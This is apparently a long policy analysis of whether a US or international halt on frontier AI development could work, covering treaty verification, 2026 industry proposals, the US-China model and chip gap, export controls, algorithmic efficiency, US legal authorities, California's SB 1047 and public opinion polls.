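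The general mechanism is more convincing than the date. A pause that lets chips accumulate becomes harder to police, even if nobody cheats. The treaty by Scher and colleagues would reduce this problem by sending new chips only to monitored facilities, so a secret program would have to rely on chips it had hidden. If that program's computing power did not grow, the response window in Gan's model would stop shrinking.

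In the model, even a weak agreement can deter cheating. At the lowest monitoring rate that is sufficient, inspectors catch only 32% of cheaters in time. That is enough to make a country indifferent between cheating and complying, but it would do little to reassure a government that thinks a single successful violation could be catastrophic.

### The milder proposals of 2026

Few people in power have proposed anything as strict as the MIRI treaty. In June 2026, Anthropic called for the option of a joint pause by labs in several countries. That month Amodei also asked for mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and for government power to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In the accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the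 talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

Amodei's September plan went further. Its first two steps, evaluators inside companies and coordination among companies in democratic countries, do not depend on China. The third step is for democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. He later added that the United States should keep its export controls during such talks. He also welcomed a new hotline for Washington and Beijing to report AI incidents to each other.

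In November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test the models. The law would require the evaluators from his September plan. A speed limit would keep AI from improving itself without restraint, and another rule would tie progress in capabilities to progress in safety.

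In *AI*, a newsletter post on the plan, Parekh (2026) notes that the government could block a training run as well as a release, which he considers close to a license to train. Amodei had earlier suggested two ways to control the pace: limiting the compute that companies use for research, and banning models that reach certain capabilities without adequate safeguards. He now prefers the second because it rewards companies for making models safer.

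This is his main technical disagreement with Barnett. A regulator can check the size of a training run in advance, but may learn what a model can do only after it exists. By then, in Barnett's view, it may be too late, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. But a compute limit also blocks large models that would have been harmless, and it becomes less effective as methods improve. Tests during training could narrow the gap between the two approaches if they detect a dangerous ability before it is fully developed.

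Anthropic has begun to apply a version of the speed limit to itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later ones. The Straits Times reports that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. If a company trained such a model every three months, a 14-day wait would leave about 11 weeks to use each one for research, while a 90-day wait would leave almost no time. Anthropic also postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

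OpenAI published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's November essay. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become, which developers would raise only after proving their safeguards work. According to Parekh, they did not specify a waiting period, a means of enforcement or a role for government.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to go public. The November principles partly meet this objection, since they would let a public agency stop a training run. But Anthropic's lobbying has been less ambitious than Amodei's essays. When the press obtained a draft bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress, the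 company's head of federal affairs said the ideas about pacing were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people treat a draft bill as a statement of what its drafters want.

Amodei's proposals would still help preserve some of the conditions on Barnett's list. Evaluators inside companies could warn a government about a dangerous model before its release, and Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), reports that Amodei supports three bills on chips and export controls. But voluntary steps and domestic laws would not let the United States and China check on each other, and without such checks neither could safely stop for long.

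### Inspections, limits on research and trust

The most obvious objection to a treaty is that neither government would let the other's inspectors into its data centers. Some data centers hold military secrets, and most hold valuable commercial ones. Barnett replies that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, although they deeply distrusted each other. He also thinks satellite images and records of power use and sales could replace some visits. He admits that leaders are unlikely to accept such inspections today, but thinks they might if inspections seemed to be the only way to avoid a catastrophe.

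Rivals accepted inspectors under START, but missiles are easier to count than copies of an AI model. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can make a country less secure. Gan's model leaves out this loss of security and counts only the resources that monitoring uses. If the loss is large, governments would accept less monitoring than the model allows, and the agreement would fail sooner.

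Restrictions on research are harder to defend. A government would have to tell scientists which ideas they may not pursue, and then convince a rival that its own scientists were obeying. Barnett suggests regular interviews with researchers and argues that few people can advance the frontier, so a secret program would have trouble recruiting them unnoticed. Scher and colleagues would restrict only research that leads toward superintelligence or weakens verification. But improvements to ordinary AI products often make frontier models better too, so the line would be hard to draw. The American government's failure to restrict the RSA encryption method also gives reason for doubt. Barnett expects any slowdown of more than a few months to need some research restrictions, but they would stop working if AI systems could do the research themselves.

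Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the draft treaty has other drawbacks. It would mean giving up some benefits of better AI and the American technological lead, and inspections might leak sensitive information. It could also give authoritarian governments new opportunities, a concern close to Belrose's fear of a permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues believe the present race carries a greater risk of this. Readers who share their view that superintelligence would probably escape human control will find that easier to accept than readers who expect companies to solve the problem in time.

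Distrust is a reason for countries to verify each other's compliance, but they must still decide to cooperate. In Gan's model, an arms race remains a stable outcome even when a pause would leave both countries better off, because neither gains by stopping alone. Barnett expects that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own developers would also be willing to punish violations. He may be right, but leaders would have to become that frightened while chips can still be traced and before a model that can do its own research spreads.

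## How far one country led and how fast others could follow

How long an American restriction would have remained effective depends on how far ahead American developers were and how much developers in other countries relied on them. The lead is fairly well documented from 2023 on, but the figures for 2020 are rough.

| | 2020 | Early 2023 | January 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home of the leading developers | US, partly UK | US, partly UK | US, partly UK | US, partly UK |
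| American share of AI compute | About 70% (2019) | No good figure | About 75% (March) | About 72% |
| Chinese share of AI compute | About 20% (2019) | Perhaps 40% (early 2022) | About 15% (March) | About 10% |
| American lead over China | About a year, judging by model size | Two to three years by estimates at the time, at most 14 months in hindsight | About four months | Three to eight months |

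### Measuring a lead in months

Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, American developers built every model at the frontier. It classifies models by the developer's country, not the data center's location, and lists Google DeepMind's models as both American and British. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. On this index, Chinese models trailed American ones by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

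Chinese researchers told Toner, Xiao and Ding in 2023 that their models were at least two or three years behind, which is hard to reconcile with that range. If the gap never exceeded 14 months, some Chinese model had matched GPT-4 by about May 2024. The researchers may have been too pessimistic, or they may have been right about how long the work would have taken without outside help, since they got a good deal of help over the following year.

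There is no comparable figure for 2020. OpenAI described GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, in May of that year, and Huawei announced a 200-billion-parameter model, PanGu-α, eleven months later. But Huawei trained its model on much less text, so matching GPT-3's ability probably took longer than eleven months.

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and it scored 139 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 137 the previous September, and o1 had scored 143 in December. R1 had therefore reached a level that OpenAI had passed within the previous four months or so.

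A lead measured in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about 8 points behind the best closed ones, which Epoch AI equates to four months. Models that do not reason step by step improved by 6 points a year, and at that pace an 8-point lead would equal 16 months. If the leader stopped, the follower would still have to gain the 8 points at its own speed, so a four-month lead could take much longer than four months to close.

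The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, examined one Chinese model closely in the spring of 2026. CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro nine tests in five fields, including two whose questions are not public. Its method treats models like students taking an exam. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer is

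1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then looks for the values that best fit the results. V4 came out level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 seemed only about two months behind. V4 scored 90% on a well-known public set of science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%, but only 44% against 78% on a private test of translating software between programming languages. DeepSeek was franker in its technical paper, where it put the model three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

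*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only cyberattacks. It estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 from June 2026 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also tested the models on attacks against simulated company networks. In one attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. It also cautions that the estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that two closed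 models made in April 2026.

Estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on July 16, vary much more. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, and Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model this strong until early 2027. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that the gap had shrunk to weeks. The Decoder reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who had a commercial interest in the answer, thought K3 matched the best public models of early 2026 in coding sessions. That would mean a lag of four to six months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found K3 well below the newest American models on cyberattacks.

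The gap also changes as new models are released. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Moonshot followed K3 in October with K3.1 Pro, which passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, put it three points behind the best closed model. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* says K3.1 Pro had matched an American model within 93 days, but was 11 or 12 points behind by early December, after American companies had released new models.

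The American lead in 2026 was roughly six months overall, shorter in ordinary coding and longer in cyberattacks. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. American companies have kept some of their strongest models to themselves, so their real lead may be longer.

### Who has the chips

Computing power is even more concentrated than good models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the United States had about 70% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity in early 2019 and China about 20%. China's share appeared to reach 40% in early 2022 and then fell to 15% by March 2025, when the American share was about 75%. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of all such machines, and according to the paper, China's peak in 2022 may be due to missing data.

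Recent estimates of China's share of AI compute differ mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to trace where chips went, and finds that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which would add about three percentage points, and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

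But China's small share of the world's AI chips was still a lot of hardware. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about two million. By the same method of counting, the 25,000 A100s used to train GPT-4 were equivalent to about 8,000 H100s, so China had enough for some 250 clusters of that size.

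In 2021, High-Flyer, the hedge fund that later founded DeepSeek, already had about 10,000 A100s. In principle, the fund could have used them to repeat GPT-4's training run in about eight months. A chip shortage is much less of an obstacle to catching up with a leader that has stopped than to overtaking one that keeps going. This weakens the single-jurisdiction claim, because a large American advantage in compute does not by itself mean that an American halt would have lasted long.

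### Whose consent the concentration required

Frontier AI development was never confined to the United States. DeepMind, in London, trained some of the largest language models of 2021 and 2022. The US government could have restricted most of DeepMind's work through Google, but it would have needed Britain's cooperation to stop the staff from continuing elsewhere.

According to MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*, American firms account for about 85% of chip design, but the chip supply chain depends on five countries in all, including Taiwan for TSMC's factories and the Netherlands for ASML's machines. TSMC also joins processors to their high-speed memory, as Epoch AI notes, and most of that memory comes from South Korea.

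The United States could have halted AI development at home without the agreement of any of these countries. The government could have worked through a few companies, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from such companies. In one respect, then, a halt would have been easier to impose in 2025 than in 2023, because a few companies under American authority owned more of the hardware.

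The United States needed its allies' help to keep other countries from catching up. Since 2019, the Netherlands had withheld permission to send ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines to China. When the United States restricted exports of chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, it claimed authority over many foreign products made with American technology, but it still wanted the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict their own companies' older machines. They agreed in early 2023, and the Dutch rules took effect that September. Chinese chipmakers used the months in between to stock up on machines.

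So the first part of the single-jurisdiction claim, that one government could stop nearly all frontier developers, was about right. The second part, that nobody would take their place, depended on at least four other governments. Those governments did cooperate, though slowly, with a policy meant to preserve an American lead. It is harder to say whether they would have cooperated with an American halt. Some might have found a halt easier to support, and others might have seen an opportunity for their own companies.

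### What followers took from the leader

Toner, Xiao and Ding argued in 2023 that Chinese developers were behind and that they depended on American research and hardware. The first claim has held up poorly, but the second has held up better, although the dependence took different forms over time.

At first, followers could catch up mostly by reading published research. Google had published the Transformer, OpenAI had published its findings on scale, and in March 2022 DeepMind showed that most large language models were too big for the amount of text their developers had used to train them. A company could get a better model on the same budget by training a smaller one on more data. Anyone could use this result for free. By the time OpenAI withheld the design of GPT-4 a year later, followers already knew most of how to build such a model.

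In 2023, followers gained the option of starting with a working design and a trained model instead of a description in a paper. Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers that February, and someone leaked the weights within about a week. In July, Meta published Llama 2 under a license that allowed most commercial use. The Chinese company 01.AI used Llama's architecture for its Yi model that November but trained the weights itself. DeepSeek's first language model largely followed the same design.

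A government that wanted a domestic halt to last would have had to act before Meta released its models, or at least to stop further releases. No American rule prevented Meta from publishing them, and it had good commercial reasons to do so, because free models made it harder for OpenAI to charge for its own. The released models were well behind the frontier, so they did not bring followers level with GPT-4, but they probably saved those followers months of trial and error.

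Distillation became the main complaint once American companies stopped publishing their methods. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. By the fall of 2026, according to 佘, three American security agencies had taken action against distillation, Anthropic had repeated its accusations, and OpenAI had published its first report on how it was fighting the practice.

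Nobody has shown how much distillation contributes to Chinese models. 佘 treats K3.1 Pro as a counterexample to the claim that they owe everything to it, since Moonshot improved its model after American companies had strengthened their defenses. This is suggestive but not a clean test, because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, and Moonshot could have collected the data before the defenses were strengthened. Chinese companies also released no new flagship model between late July and K3.1 Pro, which could mean that the defenses were working or could be an ordinary gap between releases.

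The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so much worse at developing cyberattacks than at ordinary programming. American companies try to stop their models from helping with attacks, so a follower has fewer examples to copy. If that is the reason, K3's strength in ordinary programming comes partly from American models, and its weakness in cyberattacks roughly indicates how far along Moonshot would be without them.

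### Advances that followers made themselves

Distillation copies a model's behavior from its outputs, which contain little information about how the model works inside. New designs are therefore better evidence of independent ability, and DeepSeek had several before R1. In 2024 it published a way to compress the data a model stores about earlier text, which makes long conversations much cheaper to run, and a simplified form of reinforcement learning that many other developers have since adopted. DeepSeek then used that form of reinforcement learning to train R1 on problems with checkable answers. OpenAI had not published the method behind o1 and hid most of the model's reasoning from users, so DeepSeek had to work out much of the method itself. It did so within four months of o1's first public demonstration, and then published its own method.

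Knowing that something is possible helps a follower. OpenAI had shown that a model could improve greatly by reasoning at length, so DeepSeek knew which direction to take. A follower without that demonstration might have tried the idea later or used its chips for something else.

Moonshot makes a similar claim for K3. 佘 reports that the company answered the charge of distillation by saying the model's gains came mainly from original architecture. The innovations include a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training) and a less compute-intensive form of attention (the operation that relates each word to the others). Moonshot has an interest in saying so, but Anastasios Angelopoulos, head of the evaluation company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models improve simply by learning from American ones.

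This evidence doesn't give a value for *s* in the formula *L*/*s*, where *s* is the share of its usual pace that a follower keeps after the leader stops, but it does make the extremes implausible. Chinese teams redesign the core of their models, so *s* is unlikely to be near zero. It is also unlikely to be near one, because Chinese companies have reportedly gone to considerable trouble to get American chips and the outputs of American models. *s* was probably lower in 2020 or early 2023 than it is now, because Chinese teams had less experience and fewer of the ideas they used were their own.

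### Did export controls slow China or spur it?

The export controls of October 7, 2022 barred the sale to China of chips that exceeded limits on computing speed and on the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and sold it legally in China until the United States barred it too in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20. Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s, before the United States required a license in April 2025. The United States lifted that restriction in July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports.

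For the first year, the controls had limited effect. DeepSeek said it trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 H800s, so the release of R1 is poor evidence that tight controls fail. Smuggling was also minor at first. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of about 160,000 H100s in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. The true two-year total could be less than half the estimate or more than twice it, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI also found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

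People who think the controls worked point to China's shortage of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could fall to about 1% by 2028, because Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory by then and to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. CFR calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

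The opposing argument is that the controls pushed China to build its own chip industry. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of new AI computing power in China, at least on paper. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that an executive at the company claimed Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs, but this is hard to reconcile with Huawei's output. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Moreover, China was trying to make its own chips long before 2022. Huawei trained PanGu-α on its own processors, although TSMC had manufactured them.

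Both sides may be right about different things. The controls clearly cut the amount of computing power China could buy, and they gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Scarcity probably also made Chinese developers more careful with the chips they had. The US lead in models has not grown since the controls began, though it might have disappeared without them.

A halt would have made it easier for China to catch up despite the controls. While American companies kept increasing their training runs, China needed more chips each year just to stay six months behind. If those companies had stopped at GPT-4, Chinese developers could have matched it with hardware they already had. The controls would still have delayed anyone who wanted to go far beyond that level, so they would have delayed a dangerous model several generations later for longer than a copy of GPT-4.

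### How quickly better methods replace chips

How long a chip shortage can hold back a follower depends on how quickly algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach the same ability. The standard figure is about threefold a year. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* credits a similar estimate to Epoch AI, in which efficiency doubles every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Other estimates fall far outside this range.

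| Estimate | Reduction in compute needed, per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EA Crux Project, crediting Epoch AI | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) | Language models |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, very small models | About 1.3-fold | Roughly a decade of better methods |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, large models | A little over twofold | Roughly a decade of better methods |
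| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 2023 to 2025, with post-training |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as the same ability. Older studies usually measured how well a model predicts the next word in a text. Newer ones compare scores on tests of mathematics, coding and science, and post-training can raise those scores a great deal with little compute. Developers also prepare their models for well-known tests, so some of the apparent gain may not carry over to other work. CAISI's results for V4 on public and private tests are an example.

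The estimated rate of progress also depends heavily on which models a researcher picks, including their size and developer. xAI released Grok 3 a month after R1, using nearly 90 times as much training compute, and the two scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index. R1 makes up part of the difference by doing more computation for each answer, which isn't counted as training compute.

The March 2025 version of DeepSeek's V3 took about a sixth of the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-4, released two years earlier, a reduction of about 2.5-fold a year. V3 also scored 11 points higher, so the compute needed just to match GPT-4 must have fallen faster.

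How much protection a lead in chips provides depends heavily on how fast methods are assumed to improve. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the compute it would need to match the leader's last model, and cannot get any more. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, they make up the shortage in about 25 months. At a factor of 16 it takes ten months, and at a factor of 60 less than seven.

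MIRI's range may not fit an American halt, because it was measured on followers who could learn from each new American model as the frontier moved ahead of them. After a halt, followers would still have had the published papers, the Llama weights and access to any models still on sale, but nothing new to copy. Their methods would probably have improved quickly at first, as they caught up on what was already known, and then more slowly.

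## Whether governments had the authority and the support to act

From 2020 to 2024, nearly every frontier developer was subject to American law, but no federal statute made anyone responsible for deciding whether a model was safe to train. A president who wanted to slow developers would have had to stretch a law written for something else or persuade Congress to pass a new one.

### What American law allowed

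In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock (2024) listed the older laws a government could use on AI, in order of likely usefulness: the Defense Production Act, export rules, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and consumer protection law. The Institute for Law & AI, which published the memo, thought that these laws might achieve some of the goals of a licensing system, but that a robust one "would almost certainly require new legislation".

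Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets a president put government orders ahead of a company's other work, allocate scarce materials and collect information from industry. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* warns against treating it as a law for taking over companies, since it contains many separate powers, some narrow and some potentially broad. Each must serve the "national defense". The Mercatus Center explains that the statute defines this term to include energy production, homeland security and space as well as military work. A president could perhaps have claimed so many chips for defense projects that companies had few left for training AI, but nobody tried this and a court might well have stopped it.

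Export law covers more than shipments abroad. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, the government can treat that as an export to the employee's home country. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared an emergency block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Lawyers disagree about how useful IEEPA would be for regulating AI. The Center for American Progress includes it among the powers the White House could use, while Lawfare dismisses the idea of using it to require vetting of models.

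| Power | What it could have done | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Make developers report training runs and test results | No clear authority to forbid training |
| IEEPA (1977) | Block dealings with foreign customers or investors | Does not clearly cover work at home, and exempts "informational materials" |
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Keep foreign customers and foreign staff away from a model | Does not cover American staff working in the United States |
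| New federal statute | License developers or cap training compute | Needs a majority in Congress and usually the president's signature |
| State law | Require tests and impose liability on companies doing business in the state | A governor can veto it, and Congress can override it |

The three older federal laws were in force by 2020, so a president had much the same powers then as in 2026. If anything, the courts have since made the laws harder to interpret broadly. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

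### The race argument in Washington

American officials began to worry about losing an AI race in 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies soon used this worry to argue against regulation. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that limits on technologies like facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. His notes for a congressional hearing that year, caught by a photographer, included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 twelve former defense officials made a similar case against new antitrust bills. A Politico investigation cited by the AI Now Institute found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or otherwise linked to big technology companies.

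The argument gained official standing through the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up under Eric Schmidt. In its 2021 report, the commission called for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. It also rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it doubted that Russia and China would comply. None of its main recommendations would have slowed an American developer. When the commission closed that October, Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari, who had led it with him, continued its work at the privately funded Special Competitive Studies Project.

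Politicians did not always accept the argument that foreign monopolies justified tolerating monopolies at home. President Biden rejected it in his July 2021 order on competition. But that dispute was about market power, and nobody in government was then proposing limits on AI training. Many officials came to see powerful AI as something to develop before China did, well before they had seen a model that might be worth slowing down.

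In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, ran a planning exercise in the Situation Room on how an AI arms race with China might go. The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* reports that the possibilities ranged from trade wars to real wars and perhaps the arrival of artificial general intelligence. The results are classified, so outsiders cannot know whether the participants considered slowing American companies. Sullivan has disclosed one assumption, that export controls would stay in place. He said he had not imagined a later administration rolling them back, and called this perhaps "a failure of imagination on my part".

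The exercise shows that at least one powerful official took advanced AI seriously in 2022, so ignorance doesn't fully explain what the government did. Its main response was to restrict China's access to chips that October. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that every background conversation with Biden's senior team came back to China, and that the team weighed every move by whether it would keep China from reaching advanced AI first.

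Sullivan said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 that demonstrations of language models had impressed him early in his time in office, and that he had planned on the basis that transformative AI might arrive within a few years. But he found the existential questions "too imponderable at the moment" and preferred to work on nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also thought it was too early to write detailed rules, since nobody knew where the technology was going. He wanted the government to prepare tools and decide later whether to use them. That is close to what Barnett now recommends, but little of it happened while Sullivan was in office. In October 2026, he told an audience at Harvard that the American lead was about six months and that staying ahead should not come at the expense of safety, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli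 Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

### The licensing proposal and Executive Order 14110

The AI developer OpenAI made the most direct offer to accept restriction. On May 16, 2023, two months after the open letter calling for a pause, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licenses of companies that broke its safety standards. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. If Congress had acted quickly, it could in theory have passed a licensing law in time for the next generation of models.

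Gary Marcus, who testified beside Sam Altman, also favored a new agency. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, wanted rules for particular uses of AI instead. Start-ups and supporters of open-weight models objected that licenses would protect the companies that already led the field, especially OpenAI. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline of a licensing law, but Congress never passed one.

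The delay from licensing is hard to estimate, partly because Altman did not specify the terms. If the regulator approved every applicant that completed the forms, the delay would have been a few weeks. If it could refuse a training run until the developer had shown that the result would be safe, the delay could have been years, because no developer knew how to show that. Altman's enthusiasm for licensing had faded by May 2025, when he told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for the American lead.

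With no statute coming, Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act to require companies to report large training runs and safety tests, as Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) describes. The order covered training runs of more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies also had to report the security measures protecting their weights and declare any computing cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster, running at full speed, would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

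No model then on sale had reached 10^26 operations, so the order's value was in giving the government advance notice of larger models. By the figures given earlier, xAI's Grok 3 took roughly 3.5 × 10^26 operations, well over the threshold. xAI released it in February 2025, after President Trump had revoked the order on January 20, his first day in office.

Republicans had promised the repeal in their 2024 platform, calling the order a hindrance to innovation. The order slowed nobody down, although David Sacks, who became Trump's AI adviser, said it had "hamstrung American AI companies". It did show that a president could impose a duty on frontier developers without Congress and that they would comply, but his successor ended it with a signature less than fifteen months later. A training limit based on the same authority would have been just as easy to remove, and companies would have had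 far more reason to challenge it in court.

### California's SB 1047

California could act without waiting for Washington because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and build in a way to shut the model down. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning roughly mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from events such as a cyberattack. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care.

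Google, Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. Transformer reports that Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Wiener's amendments removed a proposed state agency for frontier models and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred.

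Both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He argued that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it might therefore give the public a false sense of security.

SB 1047 would probably not have slowed the field much. Tests and a written plan cost little compared with a $100 million training run, and most developers had already promised to do something similar. The threat of a lawsuit might, however, have kept a model off the market if its developer could not make it safe. The veto is better evidence about political support, because the bill failed even though it passed by large majorities in a legislature controlled by one party, had the backing of several famous scientists and included no power to stop training.

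A year later Newsom signed a weaker law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. But the Trump administration issued an order against state AI laws in December 2025, and AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities* lists a March 2026 Commerce Department assessment of those laws.

### Polls and lobbying

In polls, the public was more willing to slow AI than its representatives were. In April 2023 YouGov told Americans that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter, and asked if they would support a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development". About 69% said yes and 13% said no, though mentioning the signatories probably raised support. Rethink Priorities, a research group, used different wording that spring and found 51% in favor of a pause and 25% against. In July the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns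 for regulation, reported that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up.

Poll results on SB 1047 depended heavily on who was asking. The AI Policy Institute found that support among Californians rose from 59% in July 2024 to 70% in late August. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favor and 46% against. The Chamber told respondents that small start-ups might be fined tens of millions of dollars and that the bill would create a new state agency to decide how companies could develop AI, although the agency had by then been removed from the bill. People whose answers depend this much on wording probably do not hold a strong opinion, and a company with money for advertising can change the wording they hear.

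Few Americans seem to have cared enough about the issue to let it decide their vote. When Gallup asked them in these years to name the country's most important problem, hardly anyone mentioned AI. A politician could therefore agree with the 69% but not act, without losing many votes.

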